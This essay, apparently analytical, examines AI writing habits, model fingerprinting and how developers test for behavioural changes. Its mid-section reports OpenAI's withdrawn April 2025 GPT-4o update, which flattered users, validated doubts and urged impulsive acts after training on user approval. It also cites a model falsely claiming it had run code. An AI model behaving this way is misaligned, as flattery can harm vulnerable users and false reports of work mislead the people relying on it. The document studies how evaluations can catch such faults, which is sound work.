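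Only 45 percent of the tells found across Sol and Astra occur in both. If Sol had 3,600 tells and Astra 3,700, the two lists together contain about 5,000 different tells and share about 2,270. Astra therefore lost about 1,330 of Sol's tells and gained about 1,430 new ones. In the simple model of turnover, the number of tells settles at c/f, where c is the number gained with each new model and f is the fraction of old ones lost. With c at about 1,430 and f at about 0.37, the count would settle near 3,900. GPT's total is already close to that level, and OpenAI could go on replacing its models without reducing it.

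The threshold causes part of this turnover. If Sol used a phrase 2.1 times as often as people do and Astra used it 1.9 times as often, the phrase counts as a lost tell, though no reader would notice the difference. Graphite could measure this effect by having one model write every article twice and comparing the two lists of tells, since any difference between them would be noise.

### The famous tells and the rest

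Druck also tracked 11 well-known features, such as formulaic endings and words that people associate with chatbots. Their average strength fell by 21 to 50 percent, depending on the model family. GPT-6 Astra uses a group of notorious words, including "delve" and "landscape", 29 percent less often than people did before ChatGPT, but it still has slightly more tells than the previous version.

The famous tells also faded faster than tells overall in Claude. With both measures set to 100 for Opus 4, the combined strength of the famous tells fell to about 50 in Opus 5 and 47 in Opus 5.5, while the total number of tells fell only to 71 and then 68.

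We would expect this if developers work from a list of complaints, but it could also happen if no developer had tried to remove anything. Words like "delve" became famous because the models of 2023 and 2024 overused them. If habits came and went at random, those words would fade in later models, and obscure new ones would replace them and keep the total up. A fairer test would start with obscure tells that Opus 4 overused as strongly as the famous ones, and check whether they faded more slowly. Graphite has published its articles and counts, so other researchers could run this test.

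Claude Opus 5.5 has 1,198 fewer tells than Opus 4, a drop of 32 percent, which is evidence that new tells don't replace lost ones one for one. Dellinger (2026), in *'This Matters': Researchers Identify Thousands of New Tells in AI Writing*, calls the process "a bit of a game of whack-a-mole", in which other tells crop up whenever a model loses one. Punto Informatico reports that Druck told TechCrunch the total stays more or less the same. That fits the GPT models and the most recent change in Claude's total, but not the drop from Opus 4.

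A lower count doesn't necessarily mean a large improvement, because many patterns may have moved from just above the threshold to just below it. But the divergence, which has no threshold, also fell from Opus 4 to Opus 5 and again to Opus 5.5. Playtech's *Claude Opus 5.5 renunță aproape complet la unul dintre cele mai evidente* reports a comparison by Arena of chat answers, which are outside Graphite's genre. From Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, ten of Arena's 12 measures of style moved in the direction that Arena considers better. The average answer also grew from 453 to 481 words, so a reader who wants a short reply may not agree that the style improved.

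It is unclear whether the decline will continue. Claude's count fell by 687, then by 393, then by 118. If each further drop were 30 percent of the one before, as the last one was, the count would level off at about 2,500. That would support the strong reading, in which some habits always remain. But the series has only four points and skips several releases, including Opus 4.7. A new training method could also change the trend.

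### What the number includes and what it misses

Dellinger advises readers to view the study with some skepticism because Graphite is a marketing company. It sells services that make clients more visible in search engines and chatbots, and a count in the thousands is good publicity. Graphite's commercial interest doesn't make the counts wrong, and anyone can repeat them because the company published the articles. What Graphite chose to count affects the totals much more than any counting error would.

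There are more tells than habits. "This matters", "matters because", "why _ matters" and "matters most" are four of Opus 5.5's tells, but all come from one habit of announcing that something is important. If Anthropic trained the model out of that habit, dozens of entries might disappear together. Changing a habit that affects few fixed phrases would barely change the total.

Article length can also change the count. Inc. Russia reports that Opus 5.5 wrote longer articles than people did. Longer articles contain more phrases, so more phrases appear in the required minimum of 250 articles. Dividing by the number of words corrects the ratio but not this minimum, so a model's count of tells could rise just because it started writing longer articles.

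Some tells may come from the task. Inc. Russia lists "article explains what" among the phrases that never occur in the human articles. A summary of an article might contain those words, and a model that has only the summary may repeat them. The same model would probably never use the phrase in a letter or a short story.

All of the figures are for English web articles that the models wrote under one prompt, so they can miss habits that appear in other settings. Opus 5, for example, overused the em dash in chat but not in these articles. The human articles also predate ChatGPT, whereas today's readers compare a chatbot's writing with today's prose. Franzen points out that a lower divergence doesn't show whether readers would think a person wrote an article or find it better.

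The count also misses grammatical habits. Reinhart's team at Carnegie Mellon University found that models use present participial clauses two to five times as often as people do, as in GPT-4o's sentence "Brian, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring". The words in these clauses vary, so no single phrase becomes frequent enough to qualify as a tell, though a reader may still notice the rhythm.

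### The Economist's comparison with its own articles

*The Economist* ran a similar test in 2026 with a different baseline. According to *How to spot AI writing*, the magazine's article as reprinted by Hindustan Times, its journalists gave ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok short summaries of *Economist* articles and asked them to write full versions without web access. The human and machine texts together came to 55,940 sentences and 1.2 million words. To make sure they weren't measuring their house style, the journalists also compared the machine texts with articles from CNN, *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*, and with popular novels published between 1950 and 2022.

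Graphite's study confirms that chatbots no longer overused "delve" and wrote "tapestry" less often. They now overused longer, plainer words, such as "significant", "increasingly" and "consequences", and nouns made from verbs, such as "expansion". Their most overused word was "and", which affects the rhythm of a text more than an occasional "delve" does, though most readers would never list it as a fault. Only Claude still used more em dashes than people, and the study came out before Opus 5.5.

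The two studies differ on commas. The Economist found that chatbots use fewer commas than human writers, whereas Inc. Russia lists frequent commas among the features that distinguish Opus 5.5 from Graphite's human authors. The studies tested different models, but their different human baselines may matter more. A magazine that quotes experts and packs its sentences with asides needs more commas than an ordinary web article. A developer who adjusted a model's comma use to match one baseline might move it further from the other.

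The Economist also concludes that machine prose comes closer to human prose with every update. That agrees with Graphite's figures for Claude and contradicts those for GPT. The article gives no measurements for older versions, so Graphite's figures are the better evidence on this point.

### Recognizing a model without a list

Like the detector Pangram, a classifier trained to tell models apart works without a list of phrases. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, collected 11,000 answers each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers per model and tested it on the rest. It identified the right model 97.1 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random guessing. The researchers themselves were right only 60 to 70 percent of the time when choosing between two models, according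 to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows Large Language Models Have Distinctive Styles*.

The models can be told apart mostly by how often each uses particular words. When Sun and colleagues removed punctuation and formatting and shuffled the words, a new classifier still reached 88.9 percent accuracy. Claude used "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less than the other four did. Such differences help identify a model, but nobody would call them tics. Five newspaper columnists would probably be just as easy to tell apart, given 10,000 texts by each. The study included no human texts, so it can't show that the models overuse anything. It supports the claim that every model has its own style, but not the stronger claim that every model has unwanted habits.

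Sun and colleagues also traced much of this style to the example answers used in training. Sampling settings contributed little, since a classifier could hardly distinguish one model's answers at different temperatures. After supervised fine-tuning on the same ChatGPT dialogues, the base versions of Llama and Gemma became so similar that a classifier told them apart only 59.8 percent of the time, down from 96.5 percent, when chance would give 50 percent. The researchers then trained two copies of a third model, Qwen, one on Llama's answers and the other on Gemma's, and a classifier told the copies apart 98.9 percent of the time. A developer who controls the example answers can therefore replace most of what makes a model recognizable, though these experiments only swapped one chatbot's style for another's.

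The signal also survived rewriting, at least partly. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rewrite the five chatbots' answers and trained a new classifier on each set of rewritten texts.

| Version of the answers | Correct model named (%) |
|---|---|
| Original | 97.1 |
| Paraphrased | 91.4 |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8 |
| Summarized in one paragraph | 58.1 |

A paraphrase changes much of the wording, so these classifiers must have relied partly on the content and level of detail of the chatbots' responses. ChatGPT tended to give long explanations, while Claude got to the point sooner. A developer could remove every overused phrase from Claude's writing without changing this difference.

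Later studies found a weaker signal after rewriting. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from different families, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Its classifier identified the right model for 81.4 percent of the original answers and 71.9 percent of the paraphrased ones. When the researchers also removed formatting, capitals and punctuation from the paraphrases, accuracy was still 55.9 percent, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing. The study used only 799 prompts, far fewer than Sun and colleagues used, and a simpler classifier, so its lower figures don't mean that newer models are harder to recognize.

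*Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (2026) reports a much steeper fall. A classifier based on word frequencies correctly identified which of seven models had written a passage 98.7 percent of the time on the original text, 53.1 percent after paraphrasing and 29.0 percent after rewriting in another style. A second classifier, built on a small language model, fell from 96.0 percent on the originals to 9.4 percent after the style rewrite, which is worse than guessing. That suggests it had learned only from original passages and relied on clues that the rewriting had removed or scrambled. Sun and colleagues trained on rewritten text, so their classifiers could learn whatever clues were left.

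Rewriting removed much of the evidence of which model wrote a passage, but the passage could still be distinguished from the study's human texts. A language model that does the rewriting probably adds its own habits. A company that used a second model to rewrite its chatbot's answers might therefore make them harder to trace to that chatbot, but readers could still recognize them as machine writing.

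## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: what a finite set of tests missed

Graphite counted the habits of models that were already on the market, but developers would rather find them before release. OpenAI has described in unusual detail how it failed to do so with an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update flattered users, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI already knew about this kind of fault, and some of its testers had sensed that something was wrong, so the case is an imperfect illustration of the argument's fifth premise, that a test suite is finite and some patterns pass unnoticed.

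### How the flattery arose

The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users can also favour answers that agree with them. The update also included fresher data and changes to memory, the information ChatGPT keeps about a user from earlier conversations. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

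Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but changes that are harmless alone can be harmful together. Suppose, as an invented example, that the existing signals score a flattering answer 0.2 points lower than a plain one, and that each of three changes adds 0.08 points in its favour. The flattering answer is still 0.12 points behind with any one change and 0.04 behind with any two, but it is 0.04 ahead with all three. By the reweighting formula from the "delve" case, training then makes flattering answers more common instead of rarer. A developer who tested the changes one at a time would not see this reversal.

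OpenAI did test the combined model before launch, so the combination alone can't explain why the flattery got through.

### Good scores and uneasy testers

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. So did the A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. OpenAI compared the old and new versions using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between answers, and their use of ChatGPT, and concluded that the users who tried the new version liked it.

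OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model, which it informally calls a "vibe check". Some of these testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. Nobody had told them to look for sycophancy, although OpenAI had been discussing that risk for a while and its published rules for model behaviour discourage it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not made that work part of the release process.

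OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the quantitative results. It launched the update because the trial users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

A larger A/B test would probably not have helped, because the test measured user approval, which the new reward signal had taught the model to earn. More participants would have given OpenAI a more precise estimate of how much people liked the flattery.

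A direct test could have used only a few hundred prompts. Suppose OpenAI had asked the old and new versions for feedback on 200 mediocre business plans, and the old one had praised 40 and the new one 80. Chance would almost never produce such a gap. The case therefore supports the weak reading of the argument, that developers catch only what they have decided to look for. It is poor evidence for the strong reading, because this fault was known, described and easy to measure.

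### The rollback and the promised changes

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, early use and feedback had made the model's flattery clear. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce it, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI published its first account of the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. The company reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, but gave few details. Willison (2025), who had called this account "relatively thin", welcomed the longer one of 2 May and compared it to the report an engineering team writes after an outage.

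In the longer of its two posts, OpenAI promised to treat personality problems as possible reasons to stop a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testers, consider an extra trial phase for volunteers and announce even small updates. OpenAI could not yet report in either post whether these measures worked. It also conceded that its evaluations "won't catch everything" and that it would keep learning about changes in tone and style from real use.

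One remedy OpenAI proposed in its first post was to let users choose among several default personalities, because no single one could suit everybody. The reward for one of these personalities, Nerdy, later caused GPT-5's habit of mentioning goblins. OpenAI began counting the mentions only because a researcher had happened to notice a few.

### Why flattery belongs with tics

The strict definition of a tic covers only words, punctuation marks and sentence patterns, so it excludes flattery. A text search would find flattery that appears as "Great question!", but not flattery that appears as agreement with a bad plan or a failure to mention an obvious objection.

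Praise also resembles a verbal tic. It is acceptable in a single answer, and sometimes deserved, but tiresome when a model calls every question great. As with "delve", a slight preference among raters or users may be enough to make it a habit.

The main difference between sycophancy and a tic such as overusing em dashes is that one flattering answer can do harm, for example by encouraging someone to stop taking medication. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) on the episode responded to an article by the journalist Kashmir Hill about people whom a chatbot's answers had sent "spiraling". OpenAI therefore had stronger reasons to test for sycophancy than for any favourite phrase. It had no test for sycophancy, which suggests that developers were checking ordinary tics even less thoroughly in early 2025.

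### How many answers it takes to notice one pattern

The argument also includes a general claim about finite tests. For patterns that software can count, we can calculate how large a test must be. Suppose a phrase appears in 1 of every 10,000 answers from a model's old version and in 2 of every 10,000 from its new one. A developer collects n answers from the new version and counts those that contain the phrase.

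Let p0 be the old rate, 0.0001, and p1 the new rate, 0.0002. If nothing has changed, the developer expects n·p0 answers with the phrase. The count varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about √(n·p0). The developer raises an alarm if the count exceeds

n·p0 + z_α·√(n·p0)

where z_α sets how many standard deviations above the expected count the alarm goes off. For a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, which also looks for decreases, z_α is 1.96.

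If the rate has doubled, the expected count is n·p1, with a standard deviation of √(n·p1). To catch the change 80 percent of the time, the alarm threshold must lie z_β = 0.84 standard deviations below this higher count. Setting the two expressions for the threshold equal gives

n·p0 + z_α·√(n·p0) = n·p1 − z_β·√(n·p1)

and solving for n gives

n ≈ (z_α·√p0 + z_β·√p1)² / (p1 − p0)²

With these numbers, n is about 99,000. The developer would expect about 10 answers with the phrase at the old rate and about 20 at the new one, and would raise an alarm if it found more than 16.

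The formula treats the answers as independent. A developer learns less from ten answers to one prompt than from one answer to each of ten prompts, because answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other. If each prompt has m answers with a correlation of ρ between them, the required number of answers grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten answers per prompt and a correlation of 0.1, the developer needs 1.9 times as many answers.

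This also assumes the old rate is known. A developer who has to estimate it from the old version's answers needs about 235,000 answers from each version.

### Checking 100,000 patterns at once

A developer who checks 100,000 patterns needs a stricter threshold, because testing each one at the 5 percent level would flag thousands by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent by the number of patterns, so each one is tested at the 0.00005 percent level. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5 percent. The stricter threshold raises z_α from 1.96 to 5.03, and the same formula then gives about 390,000 answers.

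The table shows how many answers the developer needs to detect a doubling, for a rare phrase and a fairly common one.

| Number of patterns | z_α | Old rate 1 in 10,000 | Old rate 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 99,000 | 990 |
| 1,000 | 4.06 | 275,000 | 2,800 |
| 100,000 | 5.03 | 390,000 | 3,900 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.45 | 440,000 | 4,400 |

Checking 100,000 patterns requires only about four times as many answers as checking one, because software can count every pattern in the same texts. Going from 100,000 patterns to a million adds only another 14 percent. The formula slightly underestimates the number of answers needed when counts are this small. Exact calculations with the Poisson distribution give about 115,000 answers for one pattern and 470,000 answers for 100,000 patterns, but the ratio is still about four.

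The Bonferroni correction is also stricter than most developers need. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged patterns. If 1,000 of the 100,000 phrases had really doubled, about 220,000 answers would be enough to find 800 of them, with about 40 false alarms.

At an assumed 400 tokens per answer and $20 per million tokens, 390,000 answers would cost about $3,100. If the developer also had to estimate the old rates, the test would take about a million answers from each version and cost about $16,000 in total. OpenAI or Anthropic could easily afford that for every release.

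Outside testers could not do this as easily. Axios reports that researchers often share a single access point to an unreleased model and soon reach its usage limit. At 1,000 answers an hour, collecting 390,000 would take more than 16 days.

Druck is therefore right that developers can run only a finite number of tests, but that limit is not much of an obstacle for words and short phrases. A habit that annoys readers usually appears in far more than 1 in 10,000 answers, so a developer needs fewer answers to detect it. Goblins and "this matters" could get through because nobody had counted them, though counting them would hardly have been too expensive.

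### Habits confined to certain prompts

Large samples can still miss a habit that appears only in special circumstances. Suppose a model starts using a phrase in half of its answers to one rare kind of request, which makes up 1 in 10,000 of all requests. In its other answers, it still uses the phrase at the old rate of 1 in 10,000. Among answers to 390,000 randomly chosen requests, the developer would expect about 58 with the phrase instead of 39. That is below the threshold of about 70, so the test would probably miss the habit. A tester who tried 100 requests of the rare kind would see the phrase about 50 times.

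Labs have difficulty knowing which kinds of request to test. Fifty languages, 200 topics, 20 kinds of text, ten system prompts and five lengths of conversation make 10 million combinations. Testing each combination 100 times would require a billion answers.

Most habits probably don't depend on all five conditions at once. In the Claude models Boggia examined, overuse of "not X, but Y" varied with the kind of text, appearing in speeches but not in journalism, and Opus 5 switched to double hyphens in code comments. If a habit depends on no more than two conditions, about 10,000 well-chosen combinations are enough to include every pair, and collecting 100 answers to each, or one million in total, is feasible. The test could still miss a habit that needs three or four conditions together.

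Long conversations and stored memories are harder to test because they depend on what a user has said before. A test that starts every conversation afresh would miss problems that develop over time or come from memory. OpenAI admitted that, in the April update, it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It also saw cases in which memory made the sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

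Developers can reduce such gaps by testing on the kinds of requests people actually send. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) applies this approach to safety problems. The approach should work best for common requests, since a sample that reflects ordinary use contains few unusual ones.

Developers can also forecast rare behaviour from a small test, but they have to specify the behaviour first. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce a particular behaviour, such as helping with a dangerous chemical synthesis. It found that the highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of queries grows, so a small test could be used to forecast the behaviour for up to 1,000 times as many queries.

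Even a very long search can fail to find a behaviour without showing that the model will never produce it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a search by Chowdhury and colleagues for prompts that make an open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, misbehave. The search found prompts that led the model to claim it had run code when it had not. About a million attempts found no prompt that made the model lash out at the user, and about 920,000 found none that made it recommend hard drugs.

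If those million attempts had been a random sample of users' requests, we could say with 95 percent confidence that the rate was below about 3 in a million, since a higher rate would produce at least one case more than 95 percent of the time. With 500 million requests a week, that would still allow up to about 1,500 outbursts a week. But the attempts were not a random sample, because the software was looking for prompts that would cause an outburst. Its failure suggests that such prompts are hard to find, but we can't infer from it how often outbursts happen in ordinary use.

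### Whether the number of parameters matters

The formula for how many tests a given precision requires doesn't include the model's number of parameters. A tester samples a model's answers much as a pollster samples voters, and the precision of a poll hardly depends on the size of the country. TecnoAndroid's *Testi scritti dall'AI* mentions the billions of parameters and the finite number of tests together in its account of Druck's remarks, as if the first made the second inadequate.

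The number of writing habits to test depends more on the range of text a model writes than on its size. A trillion-parameter model that answered only "yes" or "no" would have none, while a small model that writes freely in 50 languages can have thousands. Gemma-3-12B, one of the smaller models in the earlier cases, overused enough words and phrases to fill a list of 8,000.

The number of parameters may matter indirectly, because a larger model can learn finer distinctions between situations and so may have more habits that appear only in some of them. In Boggia's speeches, the smallest Claude model used "not X, but Y" at about the human rate and the two larger ones used it much more, but the three models may also have been trained differently. To isolate the effect of size, researchers would have to train models of several sizes on the same data and compare how much each model's habits vary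 between kinds of prompt.

Repairing a model by changing its parameters can have side effects, as the spread of the goblins beyond the Nerdy personality suggests. Because the effects of training are hard to predict, there is good reason to test the finished model.

### Searching for differences nobody has named

All of these calculations assume that somebody has defined the pattern. For a manner such as flattery, a developer can instead have a language model read answers from two versions and describe how they differ. Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *VibeCheck*, built a system of this kind:

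1. GPT-4o reads small batches of paired answers and proposes traits on which they differ, such as "formal" against "friendly".
2. Two other models judge which answer in each pair has more of the trait. They see every pair in both orders, because judges can favour whichever answer comes first.
3. The software drops traits on which the judges disagree too often or which hardly separate the models.
4. GPT-4o then looks for new traits in the pairs that the remaining ones fail to tell apart.

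In chats from the website Chatbot Arena, the system found that Llama 3 was friendlier and funnier than GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and commented less on ethics. The traits it found were enough to tell which model had written an answer 80 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a list of ten traits written in advance.

Dunlap and colleagues tested VibeCheck against an older study in which 200 people had compared GPT-3.5's answers with human ones. VibeCheck found eight of the ten differences drawn from that study. It missed that GPT-3.5 may invent facts and that GPT-3.5 sticks to the literal question, while people drift off topic or infer a hidden meaning. The researchers also warn that the judges are often wrong and that repeated runs can produce different traits.

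The system would easily miss a rare tic. GPT-4o usually received 20 pairs per round, and a phrase that appears in 1 percent of a model's answers has an 82 percent chance of not appearing in any of 20 answers. A broad change like the one in the April update should be much easier to spot, although Dunlap and colleagues did not test that update.

Similar tools have since found changes that developers had not announced. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on 1,000 prompts from real chats. The older version was more conversational, while the newer one used more headings, tables and mathematical notation. A count confirmed that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7 to 13.9 percent.

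They had a language model describe the differences directly. They also used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, to find the features that were more active for one version's answers. For the tables, the language model's description was more "organized and structured information", while the autoencoder's features showed more vertical bars and hyphens. A developer looking for tics might find the autoencoder's description more useful, since a text search can find those characters directly.

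Both methods failed on a version of Gemma trained to assume that its user was a woman. They correctly detected that its answers were shorter and less detailed, but they missed the assumption. Kempf and colleagues found that few of their prompts gave the model an occasion to state the assumption, and that it never did so in its answers. A method that read only those answers therefore could not have found it.

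In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) grouped prompts by subject, had a model propose one difference for each group, and tested every proposal on answers it had not seen. They used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit false alarms. To check the method, they secretly gave a model one of 36 personalities through its instructions. In every run, at least one group of unrelated prompts revealed the right personality, and on average 65 percent of the groups did. This was a fairly easy test, because instructions that set a whole personality produce large changes.

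They also examined a Llama model in which they had edited ten facts, including one about Albania's capital, Tirana. The edited model often started writing about Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union in response to unrelated prompts. A conventional test based on "yes" and "no" answers had shown almost no change.

The results depended heavily on the prompts. In a model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter, none of 135 proposed differences held up on prompts about personality and values. On prompts that asked the model to complete factual sentences, about 10 of 50 held up, and the model's answers were vaguer and less accurate. A developer who used only the personality prompts would have found no side effects from the training. Pope and colleagues also warn that their method can miss rare faults, and it does not cover conversations of several turns.

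Average scores can hide such differences too. *BehaviorBox* (2025) found that two models' overall scores at predicting text are a poor indicator of how many specific differences there are between the models, for example in formatting or sentence structure.

A developer can also compare what happens inside two models, which outside testers usually can't. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) trained a network to sort features of two models' internal activity into those the models share and those unique to one of them. The unique features included one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen3-8B and one for American exceptionalism in a Llama model. Strengthening or weakening such features changed the models' answers as expected.

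In an artificial test with known differences, their version found more of the differences than earlier designs did, but it usually raised more false alarms. They suggest that this kind of comparison could have flagged the sycophancy in the April update. Only OpenAI can check this, because it requires access to the internals of both versions of GPT-4o. The models in the study were also much smaller than today's leading ones, and the differences they highlight concern opinions and refusals, not favourite phrases.

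### Deciding which differences are faults

A successful search may produce a long list of real changes, most of them harmless. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, about 1,330 tells disappeared and 1,430 appeared, according to the estimate from Graphite's figures. One person could review all 2,760 in 46 hours, at one minute each. Reviewers may find it harder to agree on which changes are harmful. The two researchers who marked uses of "rather than" had trouble agreeing on which were annoying.

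Users' preferences alone can't determine which traits a developer should keep. Dunlap and colleagues used the traits they had found to predict which answer people would choose, and were right 61 percent of the time. People tended to prefer humour, bold type and fewer remarks about ethics. A developer who relied on such results would also keep flattery if users liked it. If OpenAI had run a search in April 2025 and found that the new version was warmer and more encouraging, those traits would still have counted in the new version's favour in the A/B test.
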